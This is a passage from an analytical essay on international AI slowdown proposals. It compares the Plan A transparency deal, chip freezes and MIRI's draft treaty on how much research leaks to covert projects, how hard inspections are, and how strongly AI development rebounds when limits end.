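| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

The author's table labels the figures for methods as the share "defended". If that label were correct, the three results would be about 22%, 27% and 43%, and leakage would be highest under the strictest rules.

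Every input is a guess, including the equal split between chips and methods, which doesn't fit the plan very well. If regulators succeed in making most progress come from chips, the share that leaks should be lower. Under total transparency, that share falls from 38% to 24% if a quarter of progress comes from methods. If governments froze the number of chips instead, nearly all progress would come from methods, and the share would approach 67%.

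A policy with a higher leak fraction can still leak less progress in total. Suppose, using made-up totals, that Plan A produced four orders of magnitude of progress and a freeze on chips produced one and a half. Covert projects would get about 1.5 orders of magnitude under Plan A, at a leak fraction of 38%, and 1.0 under the freeze, at 67%. Someone worried about espionage might therefore prefer the freeze.

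The transparency plan also describes a fourth option, banning AI research that needs a lot of compute. Inspectors would check declared chips and visit sites, but they wouldn't need to see anyone's code. The plan's table gives no security rating for research secrets under this option, because nobody would be discovering any to steal. In the scenario, governments impose this ban for about six months in 2029.

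### Davidson's case for holding back chips

Tom Davidson of Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. Plan A is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. If the agreement failed after years of building chips, an explosion would have far more of them to run on.

His figures rely on the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much compute makes the explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase by 2033 would make it 25 times faster, and a ten-thousandfold increase by 2040 about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

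A fivefold speed-up for every tenfold increase corresponds to an exponent of 0.7, close to the 0.75 that the earlier calculations used for automated research. With an exponent of 0.5, research would run 10 times faster in 2033 and 100 times faster in 2040. Nobody has observed automated research near these scales, and the most extreme figure is hard to believe, since some training steps must happen in sequence however many chips a company owns. Still, a tenfold speed-up would leave governments very little time to react.

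Unused methods would accumulate too, because companies would publish discoveries that regulators had forbidden them to use. A country that broke the agreement could use all of them immediately, and more countries and companies would also have enough chips to try.

Davidson thinks the seriousness of this problem depends on what would happen without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, making it faster could hardly increase the risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk were only 10%, Plan A could create a danger that didn't exist before.

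He would therefore ban building new chips and chip factories at first, and let methods advance slowly. He concedes that methods are likely to leak to covert projects, and that having fewer chips may force developers to use neuralese sooner.

Davidson suggests three partial remedies for the leaks:

- **Better security.** This helps under any plan, but the strict kind that RAND's experts thought necessary against a state would also make research slower and harder for outsiders to check.
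- **Methods that work only at large scale.** If a method scales as the transformer did, a covert project with a two-hundredth of the legitimate projects' compute would get less than a fifth of their gain from it. Regulators can favour such methods, but they can't decide which ones researchers will find.
- **Software designed for particular chips.** Legitimate projects would develop their methods and hardware together, so that the methods ran very badly on anything else. A covert project would mostly have old chips, which helps, although its engineers could rewrite the software.

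Davidson's best argument is that a chip freeze would be easier to reverse than Plan A. If governments start by freezing chips and find that neuralese is too dangerous, they can build more chips. If they start with Plan A and find that they can't monitor all the new data centres, they have to destroy enormously valuable equipment, and many people will resist. Davidson says he isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but he leans towards holding back chips first for this reason.

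### Letting a shortage of chips slow research

A variant would restrict chips but not research methods. In the discussion of Plan A, a staff member of Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, proposed that governments heavily restrict the supply of chips, expecting the shortage to make research continue much more slowly. The staff member guessed that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

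The guess came with no calculation, but the main equation from Whitfill and colleagues allows a rough check. If compute stops growing and human researchers do all the work, 15 years of research improve methods about as much as two to four years would at the old pace, and 30 years about as much as three to five. The guess is reasonable if dangerous AI is only a few years of ordinary progress away and people still do the research. It looks too optimistic once AI agents do much of the research, because better methods then also let the same chips run more and better AI researchers.

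One of Plan A's authors has written that a version based on limiting compute would answer Davidson's objection and be easier to enforce. Another comparison by an author is less favourable to compute limits. It gives these chances of a great future:

| Policy | Chance |
|---|---|
| Ten years of Plan A, carried out well | 95% |
| Ten years of harsh compute caps for everyone | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

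These are one person's guesses, and they don't cleanly compare limiting chips with limiting research, because the harsh caps also apply to safety research. The regulators in this example can't tell safety research from capabilities research, and much of the gap may come from that assumption. A government that could recognise safety research might exempt it from a cap, as Larsen and Dean's proposal would. The 95% estimate also depends on events following the scenario, so it excludes the chance that the deal collapses.

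Another member of the group puts that chance at about 50% in the first ten years. If the risk stayed constant, a deal would have about a 35% chance of lasting 15 years and a 12.5% chance of lasting 30. This is a serious problem for any plan that needs decades, and the main reason the comparison's author prefers Plan A to a complete halt.

The participant who doubted the regulators answered that the two countries could destroy many existing chips, the factories, and the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print circuits, which are needed to make the most advanced chips at scale. If the agreement then failed, rebuilding everything and training a leading model might take 10 to 20 years, enough time to negotiate another agreement. China's attempt to build its own EUV machine illustrates some of the difficulty. Another participant said China had been working on one since about 2019, and cited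 reports that engineers, including former employees of the only company that makes the machines, had finished a prototype in 2025. The Chinese government reportedly hoped for working chips by 2028.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's researchers would limit both training runs and research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty that could last for decades, led by the United States and China and eventually covering every country. People could go on using existing models. New training runs would fall under these rules:

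| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |

The upper limit of 10^24 operations is low by current standards, since DeepSeek used about four times as much compute to train R1. The authors chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and because better methods will make a run of that size more powerful by the time a treaty exists.

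Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed can do 10^22 operations in about 18 days, so someone could use uninspected chips for a run that needs approval. Reaching the upper limit of 10^24 would take about five years, which makes that limit much easier to enforce than the lower one.

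The draft also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for doing it here. First, steady progress in methods makes any fixed limit less effective, until even home computers become dangerous. Second, progress could jump suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone brought a 7.2-fold gain, or about two years of progress. Third, a different approach to AI might need very little compute, in which case the limits on training would fail.

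Forethought's calculation for training runs of a fixed size weakens the argument from steady progress. Methods whose benefits grow with scale stop gaining value once runs stop growing, so a compute limit would stay effective for longer and governments would have less need to ban research.

That evidence offers little reassurance about sudden jumps, though. Nearly all the progress in Forethought's fixed-size calculation comes from the transformer, the same example Scher and colleagues use. A cap might work for years and then fail after one discovery. The calculation also doesn't cover a different approach to AI. So scale-dependence makes MIRI's compute limit look stronger, but it supports dropping the research ban only for someone who thinks such surprises are unlikely or is willing to lower the limit quickly when they happen.

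A research ban is also difficult to police. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the banned research. Their plan would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find out what those people are doing. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had broken the ban.

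One critic in the forum discussion of Plan A would prefer a complete ban on AI research, but suggested strict secrecy until governments are willing to impose one. Only people with a security clearance would learn advanced methods, and China and the United States would each place officials in the other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that if someone discovered an extremely efficient method, both governments would know it and could use it secretly. The rules would keep the method from everyone else, but these two countries are the best able to run a covert project.

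### Hidden chips and inspections

For Plan A, the AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute (80% interval 0.1% to 1.4%) without giving the United States clear evidence. The central estimate is about 1.5 million H100s, more than enough for very large training runs. It doesn't account for the chance that someone finds the project later. The group expects that an American project could hide a similar amount, but has studied that less.

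In the scenario's branch about a covert project, China hides about 500,000 H100s, while legitimate AI research had about 100 million at the start of 2029. A participant asked why the project needs more than ten years for work that would have taken the leading companies about one. One of the authors replied that it has far less compute. This is consistent with the earlier economic models, in which 200 times less compute makes research about 10 times slower if the exponent on compute is 0.43 and about 50 times slower if it is 0.75. The project would need less time if it stole research methods.

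Plan A makes a hidden project less important over time, because the legitimate stock of chips keeps growing. A project with 0.5% of the world's compute in 2030 would have only 0.00005% in 2040 if it couldn't add chips. If the world stopped making chips, the project would keep its share. When a participant proposed destroying the chip factories, an author replied that even 100,000 hidden chips might then give a country a real advantage, particularly if negotiations dragged on while the project improved its methods. The participant thought this less likely, because spies would probably find the project and chips may wear out after about five years, with no new ones to replace them.

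However, more chips make inspections harder. To rule out a hidden project of 1.5 million H100s, inspectors would have to account for 99.5% of the world's compute in 2030, 99.995% once the total had grown a hundredfold, and 99.99995% in 2040. According to one reader, the plan's standard is near-certainty that inspectors have verified 99.9% of compute. If that standard still applied in 2040, the unverified 0.1% would be ten times all the compute in the world in 2030.

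Governments would also have to find the chips that already exist. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the team's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of them, and that the technology for monitoring their use is one to two years from ready. That may be too late, because by November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected the intelligence explosion in 2027. One author has warned that covert projects become much more worrying if an agreement starts after the explosion is well under way.

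A freeze on chips would be simpler to inspect than Plan A because chip factories are large and rare, and inspectors wouldn't have to judge whether each new training method is safe. They would still have to monitor existing chips, and Davidson's version would also need rules to keep methods from advancing too quickly. Inspectors would have more to do under MIRI's treaty, which covers research as well as chips.

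Countries in an agreement need a way to make decisions as well as a way to see what the others are doing. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how countries would make their compute visible to each other but gives no procedures for making decisions. Regulators would have to settle disputes about particular research methods, with large profits and possibly a great deal of power at stake. A limit on the number of chips would lead to fewer disputes.

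### What happens when a limit ends

Critics of slowdowns often say that AI would catch up once the limits ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, argues that this happens only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and only if laboratories can quickly return to where they would otherwise have been.

AI Impacts thinks that progress after a compute ceiling is lifted would fall somewhere between complete catch-up and resuming at the old speed. A laboratory that had never trained a model with 10^27 operations would probably waste some compute if it jumped straight to 10^28. It would also have missed the revenue, investment and research help that intermediate models would have brought. A government can reduce the risk of a rebound by raising the ceiling gradually instead of abolishing it all at once.

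How sharply AI development rebounds when a restriction ends depends mostly on the amount of unused compute. MIRI's treaty lets countries keep their chips, so a country that left could almost immediately attempt a training run a hundred times larger than the limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They considered destroying the chips and factories, which might force such a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but chose the milder rule to preserve safe uses of AI. A limit on the supply of chips produces a much smaller rebound because few chips are idle, although unpublished or forbidden methods could still cause a jump.

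Plan A acknowledges that its chips create the largest danger of a rebound, and proposes destroying them if the deal breaks down. According to 80,000 Hours, countries would destroy the compute built after the deal began, partly through kill switches controlled by their rivals. American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, within easy reach of the United States. Both countries would keep a smaller store of chips to fall back on.

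Davidson doubts that this would work. If an intelligence explosion took only days, inspectors might notice it too late, and the country responsible could copy its models elsewhere before anyone destroyed its data centres. Governments might also hesitate to attack. Unlike nuclear deterrence, in which fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking, this plan fails if the injured country holds back. That country would have to destroy chip factories and much of a new robot industry as well as data centres, and accept the loss of its own. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval, which would itself frighten many people.

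China would have a particular reason to hesitate. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. In the stores that would survive, the United States has 80% and China has 8%, as they did before the deal. If the United States broke the agreement and China responded as planned, China's compute would fall from more than half of the United States' to a tenth.

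If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed any chips, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today, because it would have nearly caught up in chips and could read all the published methods. Even if both sides' chips were destroyed, China would keep those methods and probably much of what it had learned about making chips. Davidson considers this a serious drawback, though he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of Chinese domination.

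Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would also give up the American lead. A freeze on chips would preserve more of that lead, since the United States would keep its large advantage in compute. That makes the freeze attractive to Americans but hard for China to accept, because China would have to stop building chips while it was far behind. Fear of superintelligence might persuade China to agree, and so might some of the sharing that Davidson wants to avoid.

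For the period before any deal, the AI Futures Project has proposed milder rules for the United States alone. The government would set minimums for how companies allocate their compute, and adjust them as tests showed models becoming more capable. It could also cap the capability of the models companies use to automate research, and raise the cap over time. The number of American chips could still grow, so the country would keep its advantage in compute if China refused to slow down.
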